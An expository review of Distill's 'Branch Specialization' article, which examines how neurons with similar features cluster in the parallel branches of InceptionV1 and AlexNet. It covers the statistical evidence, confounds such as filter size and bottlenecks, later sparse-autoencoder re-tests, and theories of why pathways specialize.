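# "Branch Specialization" and the unfinished end of Distill's Circuits thread

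## What a branch is, and what the Circuits thread was trying to do

Branch specialization is a pattern in neural networks that classify images. When designers split a layer into parallel branches, neurons that respond to similar things tend to gather in one branch during training instead of spreading across all of them. Voss, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Branch Specialization*, named the pattern and reported it in several networks. They also proposed, more boldly, that networks without branches already contain the same groupings and that branches only make them visible.

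### Neurons, features and circuits

An image classifier of this kind is a stack of layers, each made up of neurons. A neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero if it isn't. The designers decide how many neurons there are and which ones connect. Training sets the weights, so nobody decides in advance what a given neuron will respond to.

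In a convolutional network, a neuron's weights form a small filter that slides across the image. A 5x5 filter covers a square of 25 neighbouring positions at a time and uses the same weights wherever it is applied, so it detects the same feature anywhere in the image. Its outputs form a map called a channel, and the next layer's filters slide over the stack of channels from the layer below. Researchers who study circuits usually count each filter as one neuron, even though it is applied across the whole image, so a layer with 256 neurons has 256 filters.

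A feature is a property of the input, such as a curve at a given angle, that a network represents internally. In the simplest case, a single neuron represents it. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines features more generally as directions, meaning weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer.

It is easy to find out what a neuron in the first layer responds to, because its inputs are red, green and blue values and its weights can be displayed as small coloured patches. Deeper in the network, a neuron's inputs are other neurons, so its weights can't be interpreted until we know what those neurons do. One way to find out is to run many photographs through the network and collect the ones that make a neuron fire. Another is feature visualization, which *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) worked out on the network that the later circuits work would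 use. The method starts from an image of random noise, computes how each small change to the image would alter the neuron's output, changes the image in the direction that raises the output, and repeats. Without constraints, this produces high-frequency static that excites the neuron strongly, so the researchers penalise fine-grained noise or randomly shift and rotate the image between steps.

The optimised image is better than a photograph at showing what causes a neuron to respond. A photograph that excites a "dog" neuron also contains grass, a collar and a sofa, whereas everything in the optimised image is there because it raised the neuron's output. However, the procedure tends to return one extreme example and may miss the rest of what the neuron does. One neuron looked at first like a detector for the tops of dogs' heads. When the three researchers generated several different images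 at once, they found that it responded mostly to fur texture, and one of the photographs that activated it showed a spoon.

Once the features in two neighbouring layers are known, the weights between them can be interpreted. A circuit is a set of features and the weights connecting them that carry out a recognisable computation. The standard example is a family of curve detectors, neurons that each respond to a curved line at one orientation. Olah and colleagues traced how the network builds them from cruder curve detectors in the layer before. The positive weights lie along the shape of the curve, so the later neuron fires when the earlier ones have found short pieces of curve in the right places. Earlier detectors for the opposite orientation suppress it. The group then put this explanation through a demanding test of a kind that few explanations of neural networks are given. They set the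 circuit's weights by hand, using only the explanation, and obtained neurons that behaved much like the originals.

### The plan to read a whole network

The Circuits thread was an attempt to do this for an entire model. The online journal Distill published it as nine short articles between March 2020 and April 2021, with commentary from experts in neighbouring fields and an open chat channel for collaborators. It mainly studied InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, a classifier that set the state of the art in the 2014 ImageNet competition for recognising objects in photographs. The plan was to go through InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons one by one and read the connections between them, a large task but a feasible one for a determined group.

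*Zoom In* opened the thread with three claims that Olah and colleagues called speculative: networks consist of understandable features, weights connect these features into understandable circuits, and similar features and circuits form in different networks. The group then sorted the 1,056 neurons of the first five layers by eye into families such as curves, colour contrasts and fur. It wrote whole articles about some neurons but spent only a few minutes on many others, and it acknowledged that some families were grouped only for convenience.

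The most serious obstacle, which they had met early, was polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. One neuron late in InceptionV1 fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Feature visualization shows whiskers and shiny bonnets, with no subtle property they share. Such neurons make weights hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations, which can't be told apart from the weight alone.

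Olah and colleagues traced one example of how this happens. A middle layer of InceptionV1 has a clean car detector, which responds to windows above and wheels below. In the next layer, the car feature is spread across a number of neurons that mainly detect dogs. They called this superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have neurons by using overlapping combinations of neurons. This could work because an *n*-dimensional space has at most *n* mutually perpendicular directions but exponentially many that are nearly perpendicular. As long as cars and dogs seldom appear together, a later layer can tell them apart, and the network needs fewer neurons.

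### From veins to organs

Even without superposition, working through a network circuit by circuit is slow. In a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah said the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters. The largest language models at the time had hundreds of billions. One way he saw to close that gap was to find larger structures, "tissues" made of many circuits, and reason about those.

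Voss and colleagues wrote that most of the thread had studied the neural network equivalent of "tiny little veins", while anatomists rely mostly on larger units such as the heart, the respiratory system, or a region of the brain. They credit Brice Ménard with pushing them to look for similar units in neural networks. They called the patterns they found, which were larger than a single circuit, structural phenomena. Branch specialization was one of three, alongside equivariance and weight banding.

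Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, later explained why this matters to the whole enterprise. Breaking a network into features is supposed to make it tractable by letting a person think about one feature at a time. But a large model may have too many features for anyone to take in. In that case the method only works if the features are organised, just as a schema can make a database with millions of entries understandable. A branch that collected all the curve detectors would provide some of that organisation, and researchers would not have to work out its boundaries, because the architecture sets them.

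### Branches by design

Voss and colleagues define a branch as a sequence of layers that temporarily has no access to information passing in parallel through other parts of the network, while later layers receive information from both. The separation has to be temporary because two halves that never rejoined would be two networks.

The clearest example is AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton that did much to start the deep-learning boom. To train it efficiently, they divided it between two graphics processors, and the two halves of its first two layers exchange no information until they rejoin after the second layer. Although no theory of vision motivated the split, the designers noticed that colour detectors had ended up on one side and black-and-white edge detectors on the other.

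InceptionV1 has branches almost throughout. After a few ordinary layers come nine blocks, each with four branches that start from the same input. One branch applies 1x1 filters, which look at a single position and mix its channels. Two others apply 3x3 and 5x5 filters. The last takes the largest value in each small neighbourhood, an operation called pooling, and then applies 1x1 filters. At the end of the block the network stacks the four sets of outputs into one layer. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Going deeper with convolutions*, give the size of every branch. The first three blocks, which the Circuits authors call mixed3a, mixed3b and mixed4a, are the ones that matter most for branch specialization:

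| Block | Channels entering the block | 1x1 branch | 3x3 branch | 5x5 branch | Pooling branch | Total neurons | Channels reaching the 5x5 filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mixed3a | 192 | 64 | 128 | 32 | 32 | 256 | 16 |
| mixed3b | 256 | 128 | 192 | 96 | 64 | 480 | 32 |
| mixed4a | 480 | 192 | 208 | 48 | 64 | 512 | 16 |

The 5x5 branch has only an eighth of the neurons in mixed3a, a fifth in mixed3b and under a tenth in mixed4a. A suffix names the branch, so mixed3b_5x5 means the 96 neurons in the 5x5 branch of mixed3b.

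The last column needs explaining. A 5x5 filter needs 25 weights for every channel it takes in, so applying 32 of them directly to the 192 channels that enter mixed3a would take 25 × 192 × 32 = 153,600 weights. Szegedy and colleagues first use a layer of 1x1 filters to compress the 192 channels to 16 mixtures, a reduction to one twelfth according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021). The compression takes 3,072 weights and the 5x5 filters then take 12,800. The total is 15,872, about a tenth of what the direct approach needs. The compression harms the network less than one might expect because outputs at neighbouring positions are highly correlated, according to *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015), so some of what the larger filter would combine is redundant.

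This narrow passage, or bottleneck, means that all 32 neurons of mixed3a_5x5 work from the same 16 mixtures. If none of the 16 carries some piece of information, no neuron in the branch can get it from elsewhere in the block. Neurons in mixed3a_5x5 also receive nothing from the 3x3 neurons beside them, but this isolation lasts only until the next block, where every branch of mixed3b has access to all 256 outputs of mixed3a. The Circuits articles show the weights of a neuron behind a bottleneck by multiplying the two sets of weights together, as if they were a single layer. They acknowledge that this skips a step, since the 1x1 filters set negative values to zero before passing anything on.

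### Residual networks, the disputable case

By 2021, explicit branches had become less common and residual networks very common. How widely branch specialization applies therefore depends a good deal on whether residual networks have branches.

On its face it doesn't. A residual network is a long sequence of blocks, each of which computes something from its input and adds the result back to that input. With an input *x* and two blocks *f* and *g*, the first block gives *x* + *f*(*x*), and the second adds *g* of that, so that the output is

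*x* + *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x* + *f*(*x*)).

In an ordinary network the output would be *g*(*f*(*x*)), and the first layer would affect it only through the second. Here *f*(*x*) is a separate term in the output, so later layers receive it alongside the contribution of *g*, much as they would receive the outputs of two branches. If adding *f*(*x*) changes *x* only a little, or only in ways that *g* is insensitive to, then *g*(*x* + *f*(*x*)) is close to *g*(*x*). The output is then close to *x* + *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*), and the two blocks are parallel branches with a common input.

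This reading ignores the *f*(*x*) inside the brackets, which means that the second block receives the output of the first. By the definition above, *f* is isolated from *g*, but *g* has full access to *f*. Voss and colleagues therefore call the blocks parallel "to some extent".

That extent can be tested. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) described a residual network as a bundle of paths, each going through some blocks and skipping the others, so that *n* blocks give 2<sup>*n*</sup> paths. This describes how data flows, but the output can't be split into separate contributions from each path, because the blocks are not linear. They then deleted parts of trained networks. Deleting any one block from a 54-block residual network trained on small images made no noticeable difference, apart from a modest loss of accuracy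 at the few blocks that shrink the image. Deleting any one layer from a conventional 15-layer network reduced its accuracy to chance. When they reordered the residual network's blocks, the error rose smoothly with the amount of shuffling.

The result favours the parallel reading, because deleting *f* should have badly damaged *g* if *g* depended heavily on *f*. It doesn't settle the matter, because a sequential reading predicts much the same result. *Multi-level Residual Networks from Dynamical Systems View* (2017) presents this reading alongside the many-paths one. In it, the first block in a stage makes a rough estimate of a representation and the following blocks refine it, so losing one refinement out of many would also do little harm. The two readings suggest different things about specialization, because blocks that refine a single shared representation have no obvious reason to divide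 the features among themselves. The question remains open, and *On residual network depth* (2025) still treats the many-paths view as a subject of debate.

Voss and colleagues report that residual blocks typically specialize in very deep networks, such as the 152-layer ResNet-152. They guess that at such depth a block's exact position hardly matters, so the parallel aspect dominates the sequential one. They also see an advantage in how residual blocks combine information. Conventional branches save weights by omitting connections but need many weights to mix their contents again, whereas residual blocks need few because they all add into one running sum. They expect that sum to be unusually polysemantic as a result, and advise researchers to look for features inside the blocks. However, they don't give counts for specialization in residual blocks like those they give for InceptionV1.

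## Which features cluster, and how strong the evidence is

### Colour and edges in AlexNet

The oldest example is the first layer of AlexNet, which has 96 filters, 48 on each of two graphics processors. Each filter covers a patch of 11 by 11 pixels. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton printed images of all 96 in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. The colour detectors are on one processor, and the edge detectors, many of them striped patches known as Gabor filters, are on the other. They wrote that this happened "during every run", whatever the random starting weights, although the processors could swap roles. Their discussion is three sentences long and doesn't include how many runs they made or how complete the split was.

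In *Branch Specialization*, Voss and colleagues credit this observation and extend it to the second layer, where their feature visualizations show the same division. They provide only the images, without a count.

AlexNet's halves separate again in the fourth and fifth layers, where filters receive input only from filters on the same processor. Voss and colleagues found no overall split of features between these halves. They saw what looked like dozens of small clusters of neurons, each on one side or the other, but acknowledged that they might be "seeing patterns in noise".

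Vision scientists have measured the colour split more carefully. Flachot and Gegenfurtner's *Processing of chromatic information in a deep convolutional neural network* (2018) reported, three years before the Distill article, that AlexNet's early layers separate chromatic from achromatic information. For *An analysis of information segregation in parallel streams* (2024), Tamura built a variant of AlexNet whose two streams stay separate through all five convolutional layers, and trained 16 copies from random starting weights. Tamura scored each filter for colour as 0.5 − 0.5*r*, where *r* is the lowest correlation between any two of its red, green and blue weight sets. A filter that treats the three colours identically scores 0, and one with exactly opposite weights for two of them scores 1.

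The two streams differed significantly in first-layer colour scores in 12 of the 16 networks. In one network the median score was 0.46 in one stream and 0.005 in the other. In another, both medians were close to zero and the streams didn't differ. At the threshold Tamura used, chance alone would produce a significant difference in fewer than one network out of 16, so the tendency is real. But the claim that it appears in "every run" looks too strong, at least for this variant, and the separation varied a good deal even among networks trained with the same settings.

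For the later layers, Tamura applied feature visualization to each filter and scored the resulting image for colour. The streams differed in colour in 15 of the 16 networks at the second and third layers, and in all 16 at the fourth and fifth. This doesn't show whether the later layers of the original AlexNet differ in the same way, because its third layer mixes the two halves and Tamura's streams never mix. Networks with a large colour difference in the first layer also tended to have a large one in later layers, which suggests that the later differences partly come from the first layer.

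### The counts in InceptionV1

According to Voss and colleagues, specialization is easiest to see when a branch makes up a small part of its layer, because it can then hold a narrow selection of the layer's features. Their main evidence therefore comes from the 5x5 branches of InceptionV1. The table compares their feature counts with the average number of such features that would fall in the branch if training placed them at random.

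| Branch | Share of the layer's neurons | Features that gather there | Count in the branch | Average under random scatter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mixed3a_5x5 | 32 of 256 | Black-and-white versus colour detectors | 9 of 9 | 1.1 |
| mixed3b_5x5 | 96 of 480 | Curve-related features | 30 of 30 | 6 |
| mixed4a_5x5 | 48 of 512 | Complex shapes and 3D geometry | No count | – |

The detectors in the first row distinguish coloured areas from colourless ones. The second row covers simple curves, double curves, circles, spirals, S-shapes and some others. "Branch Specialization" gives only a description for mixed4a, because the group had never sorted that whole layer into families and so couldn't say how many shape detectors lay outside the branch.

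The counts show that every member of a family is in the branch, but the branch also contains other neurons. The nine detectors make up 28% of mixed3a_5x5, and the 30 curve-related neurons make up 31% of mixed3b_5x5. Voss and colleagues also say that mixed3b_5x5 has a disproportionate number of boundary, eye and fur detectors, many of which share components with curves, but they don't give numbers for these.

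### What the chance calculation rules out

Suppose that training placed the nine detectors of mixed3a at random among the layer's 256 neurons. The first would land in the 5x5 branch with probability 32/256. That would leave 31 places in the branch out of 255 in the layer, so the second would join it with probability 31/255, and so on down to 24/248 for the ninth. Multiplying the nine fractions gives the same result as dividing the number of ways to choose nine neurons from the branch by the number of ways to choose nine from the layer:

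C(32, 9) / C(256, 9) ≈ 2.5 × 10<sup>−9</sup>

That is about one in 400 million. The same calculation for the curve-related features of mixed3b gives

C(96, 30) / C(480, 30) ≈ 1.7 × 10<sup>−23</sup>

Both results agree with *Branch Specialization*, which gives probabilities of less than 1/10<sup>8</sup> and less than 1/10<sup>20</sup>. (Some web copies of the article lose the superscripts and print 1/108 and 1/1020.) These probabilities are so low in large part because the branches are small. If the mixed3a branch had been half of its layer, as in AlexNet, the probability of nine out of nine would have been about one in 600.

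People drew the categories by hand, which is one reason for caution. The group published its families the year before it published the counts, but "curve-related" pools several of them, and someone who knew which branch a doubtful neuron was in might have let that influence how they classified it. A few such errors would hardly matter, because even if five more curve-related neurons existed elsewhere in mixed3b, making the count 30 out of 35, the probability of at least that many being in the branch by chance would be only about 2.5 × 10<sup>−18</sup>.

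The researchers also chose their examples after looking. Olah first noticed the pattern, and the article credits the discovery to an early version of Microscope, Schubert's tool for browsing the neurons in a layer. Searching many families and branches raises the chance of a striking coincidence, but even with a thousand combinations, each as improbable as the mixed3a result, that chance would be at most about 2.5 in a million. Selection does distort the impression of how typical these cases are. Voss and colleagues don't give comparable counts for the other families in these layers or for the other three branches, so we can't infer from two perfect scores how much of a layer is organised this way.

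A more serious problem is that the members of a family aren't independent. Curve detectors for different angles draw on similar earlier features, so once a few have formed in a branch, the rest may follow. If the 30 curve-related neurons formed in five groups, each entirely within one branch, the chance of all five ending up in the 5x5 branch would be roughly (1/5)<sup>5</sup>, or one in 3,125. If the nine colour detectors formed as a single group, the corresponding chance would be one in eight.

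In a sense this concedes the point, because Voss and colleagues use "specialization" to mean that related neurons end up in the same branch. Their tiny probabilities do rule out each neuron landing in a branch independently of related neurons. The probabilities are much weaker evidence that the 5x5 branch in particular attracts curves, since all the counts come from one trained network. Voss and colleagues say that curve branches seem common in other models, but that they have carefully characterised only mixed3b_5x5.

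### Filter size, bottlenecks and the "smallest" branch

The 5x5 branch also differs from its neighbours in ways that could sort features even if similar features had no tendency to cluster. The most obvious is filter size. A curve extends over several positions, so a 1x1 filter, which covers only one, can't assemble it from shorter pieces. It would not be surprising if the 1x1 branch had few or no curves.

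That alone doesn't explain the count. Without the 1x1 and pooling branches, mixed3b has 192 neurons with 3x3 filters and 96 with 5x5 filters. The probability that all 30 curve-related features would fall among those 96 by chance is still about 1.4 × 10<sup>−16</sup>. For the objection to hold, curves must strongly favour 5x5 filters over 3x3 ones, which is quite possible.

Voss and colleagues acknowledge that filter size could explain the clustering, but argue that it isn't the whole explanation. The adjacent layers mixed3a and mixed3b contain fairly similar features at the same scale, so if only filter size mattered, they would expect to find curves in mixed3a_5x5 and colour detectors in mixed3b_5x5, and they find neither.

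This is a good answer to the simplest version of the objection, that 5x5 filters always attract the same kind of feature. It is less convincing if the objection is that the features that benefit most from a wide filter change from layer to layer. Mixed3b receives the outputs of mixed3a, so it can build larger and more complex shapes, and a wide filter may help more with curves there. The two branches are also poorly matched, because mixed3b_5x5 makes up a larger share of its layer and its 5x5 filters receive twice as many channels.

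A second confound, which "Branch Specialization" doesn't discuss, is the number of compressed channels each branch's filters receive. In the architecture that Szegedy and colleagues published, the 5x5 filters receive 16 channels and the 3x3 filters 96 in both mixed3a and mixed4a. In mixed3b, the figures are 32 and 128. Features that can share a few inputs might do well behind the 5x5 branch's narrower bottleneck, whatever the size of its filters.

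Retraining InceptionV1 with equal filter sizes and equal bottlenecks, or with the filter sizes swapped, would help separate these explanations, but Voss and colleagues don't report doing so. AlexNet's two halves specialize even though they have the same filter sizes, so specialization doesn't require different filter sizes. Filter size could still determine which branch of InceptionV1 gets the curves.

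By the published sizes, the 5x5 branch is the smallest outright in only one of the nine blocks, mixed4a, although "Branch Specialization" describes it as the smallest. In mixed3b it has 96 neurons and the pooling branch has 64. In the other seven blocks, including mixed3a, the two are the same size. This matters because the article links clear specialization to small branches. The pooling branch is as small as the 5x5 branch or smaller in eight of the nine blocks, which makes it a natural test of that link, but the article doesn't describe what the pooling branches contain.

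### Looking again with sparse autoencoders

All of these counts rely on each neuron representing one feature. If InceptionV1 stores features in superposition, a curve feature could have its most obvious neuron in the 5x5 branch and still depend on neurons in other places. Counting neurons would not reveal that dependence.

A sparse autoencoder gives a way to check. It is a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activity as a few active features out of a large dictionary. If *x* is the list of all the neurons' outputs at one position in an image, the autoencoder approximates it as

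*x* ≈ *b* + *f*<sub>1</sub>(*x*)*d*<sub>1</sub> + *f*<sub>2</sub>(*x*)*d*<sub>2</sub> + …

Here *b* is a constant and each *f* is the strength of one feature, with most strengths zero at any given moment. Each *d* is a direction with one entry per neuron. In mixed3b, each direction has 480 entries, 96 of them for neurons in the 5x5 branch, so a researcher can measure how much of each feature lies in that branch instead of assigning the whole feature to one branch.

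Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, originally expected each feature to sit within the branch that had the most suitable filter, so the main experiment saved computing power by training an autoencoder on only the 5x5 branch of mixed3b. The autoencoder found curve detectors at angles that no single neuron covered. It also split a neuron that the Circuits group had listed as a double curve detector, mainly into two single-curve features and one double-curve feature. The double-curve feature shrank as Gorton pushed the autoencoder towards sparser descriptions. The 2021 count of 30 curve-related features is a count of neurons, including double curve detectors, so the number of distinct features may be different. The new curve detectors can't by themselves show that curves are concentrated in the 5x5 branch, because the experiment covered no other branch.

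Gorton then trained autoencoders on all four branches of mixed3b together. The share of a feature's positive weight in the 5x5 branch ranged from almost nothing to about 80%. Curve detectors were disproportionately common among the features most concentrated there, which supports the 2021 finding with a method that doesn't depend on sorting neurons by hand. However, many features seemed to be spread across branches, and Gorton concluded that this cross-branch superposition was much more significant than expected.

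All 30 curve neurons are in the mixed3b_5x5 branch, but the division is less clean when features are measured as directions. Even the best examples then have about a fifth of their weight outside the branch. Studying mixed3b_5x5 alone would reveal many curve features but miss part of how the network represents them.

Gorton also made preliminary measurements in two later layers. Mixed4e resembled mixed3b. In mixed5b, the last branched layer, a small fraction of features were very concentrated in the 5x5 branch, and most were spread more widely across branches. Gorton didn't identify the concentrated features. Gorton suggested that superposition might have hidden some specialization from the Circuits group, which looked at neurons.

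Bozoukov (2025) examined the layers in between, mixed4a to mixed4e, in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*. This appears to be the most recent re-test on InceptionV1, and Bozoukov presented it at a workshop on mechanistic interpretability for vision. The autoencoders covered whole layers and kept only the 32 strongest features at each position. In mixed4a_5x5, Bozoukov found features for complex geometric shapes, as Voss and colleagues had described. In the 5x5 branches of mixed4b and mixed4c, many features responded to animals in a particular pose or part of the image, and in mixed4d and mixed4e they responded to particular species. Colour features relied heavily on the 1x1 branch of mixed4d.

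These results suggest specialization, but the design can't establish how strong it is. Bozoukov selected examples and didn't classify all the features in any layer, so we don't know how many animal features lie mainly in the 3x3 or 1x1 branches. That comparison is essential because a search of almost any branch in these layers might find many animal features. By Tamura's count, 398 of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, the training data, are animate.

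The threshold for calling a feature specialized is also low. Bozoukov counts one mixed4c feature as specialized because about 40% of its norm (the length of its direction) comes from the 5x5 branch, which has 64 of the layer's 512 neurons. If a feature drew equally on every neuron, that branch would account for 12.5% of the squared length but about 35% of the length, since the square root of 0.125 is roughly 0.35. Bozoukov doesn't say how the share was computed, so 40% could be more than three times what an even spread would give or barely above it. The same doubt applies to the animal-part features of mixed4d, which mostly fall between 40% and 60%. Gorton's 80% for mixed3b is well above an even spread on either calculation, although Gorton too noted that it isn't clear where to draw the line for a feature "concentrated on a branch".

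Bozoukov also argues that the same kinds of feature recur in the same kinds of branch from layer to layer. The first piece of evidence is a circuit in which mixed4b features for animals facing left and right feed an animal-face feature in mixed4c, which feeds features for white fur and dogs' legs in mixed4d. All of them draw most heavily on the 5x5 branches. The second is a pair of two-dimensional maps of the feature directions in mixed4b_5x5 and mixed4c_5x5, which have similar ring-like outlines. One chosen circuit shows that such a chain exists, but not that chains within 5x5 branches are more common than chains that cross between branches. The similar maps are even weaker evidence, because two sets of features can form similar outlines without representing the same things.

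## Why features cluster, and whether branches reveal structure already there

Voss and colleagues make two claims about why branches specialize. The first is that during training, the early and late parts of a branch push each other towards the same kind of feature. The second, bolder claim is that branches only expose groups of features that unbranched networks already contain. Either claim could be true without the other. Training might create the groups only when a designer has divided the network into branches, or the groups might exist in all networks and end up in separate branches for some other reason.

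### The feedback loop

In a network with two parallel branches of the same shape, each with two layers, the weights start out random, but a few first-layer neurons in one branch might by luck respond slightly to short pieces of curve. Training changes each weight in whatever direction reduces the network's error, and a second-layer neuron can only combine the outputs of its own branch's first layer. A second-layer neuron in this branch can therefore reduce the error more easily by becoming a curve detector than a colour detector. Once a few have done so, the corrections passed back through their weights sharpen those first-layer neurons' response to pieces of curve, which makes it even easier for the next second-layer neuron to reduce the error by detecting curves. The other branch may meanwhile specialize in colour by the same process.

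Voss and colleagues also suggest that if a network has to consist of pieces that exchange little information, it makes sense to keep similar features together, because they probably need to share more information. This explains why the arrangement would work well, while the loop is meant to explain how training finds it. They offer both explanations as intuition, label their diagram of the loop "hypothetical", and report no experiment on it. One could test the loop directly by planting detectors for pieces of curves in the first half of one branch and checking whether curve detectors then form in its second half.

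Bozoukov asks whether the same reasoning extends from the two halves of a branch to branches in successive blocks of InceptionV1. The argument seems weaker there, because the branches recombine after every block and nothing confines the loop to the 5x5 branches. If similar features recur in those branches, the shared filter size or the narrow bottleneck is a more natural explanation.

### How one pathway wins a feature

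The loop needs at least two layers, so specialization should get stronger as branches get deeper. *Learning dynamics of deep linear networks with multiple pathways* (Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice, 2022), the closest mathematical work, finds this in simplified networks whose neurons only multiply and add, without setting negative values to zero. Parallel pathways start from the same input, and the network adds up their outputs. A feature here is an input pattern paired with the output pattern it predicts. The network has to learn how strong each pairing is, and the pathways can divide that strength between them in any way.

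Suppose that each of the *D* layers in a pathway multiplies a feature by the same small number *a*, so that the pathway contributes *a*<sup>*D*</sup>. The push on *a* in each layer is then proportional to

*a*<sup>*D*−1</sup> × (the error that remains),

and the pathways share the same error. Let one pathway start with an *a* that is 10% larger. With *D* = 2, both grow by the same percentage at each step and the lead stays at 10%. With *D* = 3, the leader's percentage growth is initially 10% faster, and with *D* = 7 it is 61% faster, since 1.1<sup>5</sup> is about 1.61. As the leader learns the feature, the error disappears, and the other pathway stops growing before it has contributed much.

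Simulations with 1,000 neurons per layer in each of two pathways agreed. With *D* = 2, features were spread fairly evenly. By *D* = 7, the strongest features had concentrated in one pathway or the other, depending on the random starting weights. Adding either of two common nonlinear functions did not change the trend.

This supports the idea that a small early advantage reinforces itself, but it doesn't explain why *similar* features end up together. In the linear theory, each feature has its own race, and Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice point out that different features need not end up in different pathways. But the theory also gives no reason for curves of different angles to end up in the same one. If the races were independent, related features would scatter across the branches, so something has to link the races. The obvious candidate is that related features share inputs, as in the proposed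 loop.

Two later studies of linear networks show that early conditions strongly affect which pathway learns a feature. In *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023), a temporary early deficit in one of two pathways led the other to learn more of a feature, and the effect grew with depth. Jarvis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation*, treated two neurons as competing pathways. The neuron whose outgoing weight was larger relative to its incoming weights learned faster, and with a large enough imbalance it finished before the other had begun. In their paper, specialization means that one neuron accounts for a whole feature while the others stay inactive, which is much narrower than related features gathering in a branch.

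A pathway that takes over a feature may later lose part of it to another pathway. The calculation above assumes that training moves in tiny steps, but real training often uses large ones. With step size *η*, training can settle at a solution only if the error surface there has a curvature below 2/*η*. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proves that spreading a feature evenly over *H* pathways of *L* layers, instead of leaving it in one, multiplies that curvature by *H*<sup>2/*L* − 1</sup>. For two pathways of 20 layers, the factor is about 0.54. In the paper's simulations with large steps, one pathway took over at first, as in the earlier theory. The network then began to oscillate around the solution, and the oscillations moved part of the feature into the other pathway. The same sequence occurred in a small nonlinear network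 with two pathways of three layers.

Kim and Lee's result concerns how pathways share a single feature, so it doesn't contradict the counts in InceptionV1. It could help explain why Gorton found many mixed3b features spread across several branches, but Kim and Lee didn't study convolutional networks.

### What trained branches do

In *What Matters in Branch Specialization?*, Li and Deza (2021) trained small two-branch networks to predict two properties of striped patches from images. They then silenced one branch at a time to see which task each branch carried out. They use "specialization" to mean that one branch carries out one task.

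In their first design, the tasks were to report the angle of the stripes and the average colour. One branch was convolutional, which suits edges, and the other was fully connected, which suits averages. In all ten runs, the convolutional branch handled the angle task and the fully connected branch handled colour. They then used two identical convolutional branches and replaced colour with stripe size. Over five runs, the branches still tended to divide the tasks, though less completely. Finally, they alternated between training on the angle and size tasks instead of training on both together. The table gives the average squared error on the angle task.

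| Tasks and training | Both branches active | Better branch only | Other branch only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle and colour together, different branches | 0.0074 | 0.0074 | 0.3367 | 0.3367 |
| Angle and size together, identical branches | 0.0079 | 0.0498 | 0.2724 | 0.3381 |
| Angle and size, switching every epoch | 0.0065 | 0.0065 | 0.3392 | 0.3392 |
| Angle and size, switching every 10 epochs | 0.0835 | 0.1247 | 0.2453 | 0.3397 |

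When the tasks switched every epoch (one pass through the training data), one branch alone handled angle, but when they switched every ten epochs, both branches contributed. However, the networks on the ten-epoch schedule were more than ten times worse at the task with both branches active, so poorer learning, rather than the schedule itself, may explain part of the difference.

The identical branches specialized, so specialization doesn't require branches to differ. When they do differ, as the unlike branches did, the difference can determine which branch takes which task. That makes the filter-size objection more plausible for InceptionV1, although Li and Deza compared convolutional with fully connected branches, not branches with different filter sizes. They also didn't test the feedback loop. They expected future work to find one, but theirs would act *between* branches and push their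 functions apart, whereas the one in "Branch Specialization" acts between the two halves of a single branch.

In *Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition* (2022), Brokman and Gilboa describe a mechanism of this between-branch kind. They trained 16 identical branches on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and summed their outputs. Some branches became important for particular categories, while others produced almost no output. Branches also specialized within categories. One had its highest confidence on close-ups of the heads of horses, deer and large birds, and another on views of their whole bodies.

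If *f* is the summed output, *L* the error and *v<sub>k</sub>* the output of branch *k*, then the gradient for a weight *w* in that branch is a product of two factors:

∂*L*/∂*w* = (∂*v<sub>k</sub>*/∂*w*) · (∂*L*/∂*f*)

The left factor is specific to the branch and measures how much the weight can change that branch's output. The right factor, which all branches share, measures how the total output needs to change. Once the branches together classify an image correctly, the shared factor is close to zero, so that image barely changes any of them. If one branch learns to recognize horses early, the others therefore get little training signal to learn them.

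This mechanism doesn't need branches with an early and a late half. Brokman and Gilboa found a similar division of labour in a toy problem where each branch was a single neuron, and in one example with 20 branches, only three were active. So branches can divide the inputs among themselves without the loop that Voss and colleagues propose. But Brokman and Gilboa classify branches by the images they handle, not by the features inside them. A branch for close-ups might contain a mix of curve, colour and fur detectors.

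Separation alone may not be enough to produce specialization. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) built networks from two modules of 25 neurons and showed each module a different handwritten digit. The network had to output one digit if both were odd or both even, and the other digit if not. Each module could do its part by recognising its own digit and passing on a single bit, odd or even, so the task seems well suited to specialized modules. The researchers varied *p*, the proportion of possible connections between the modules that were present, and measured how well they could read each digit from each module.

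They described the separation with a standard score, *Q*, which compares the connections inside modules with the number expected if the same connections were placed at random. For their networks,

*Q* = (1 − *p*) / 2(1 + *p*),

which runs from 0 for full connection to 0.5 for none. Even above *Q* = 0.4, where fewer than one in nine of the possible cross-connections remained, the modules specialized only weakly. Specialization rose sharply only near complete separation. It was also stronger when modules had few neurons, and much weaker when both modules received both digits.

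InceptionV1's branches are hard to place on this scale. Within a block they are completely separate, which favours specialization, but they all receive the same input, which works against it. Béna and Goodman found that with shared input, the size of the modules mattered most, and modules specialized when one alone was too small to recognise both digits. This fits the observation that small branches specialize most clearly, although Béna and Goodman use "specialization" to describe which information a module carries, which doesn't require similar features to be grouped together.

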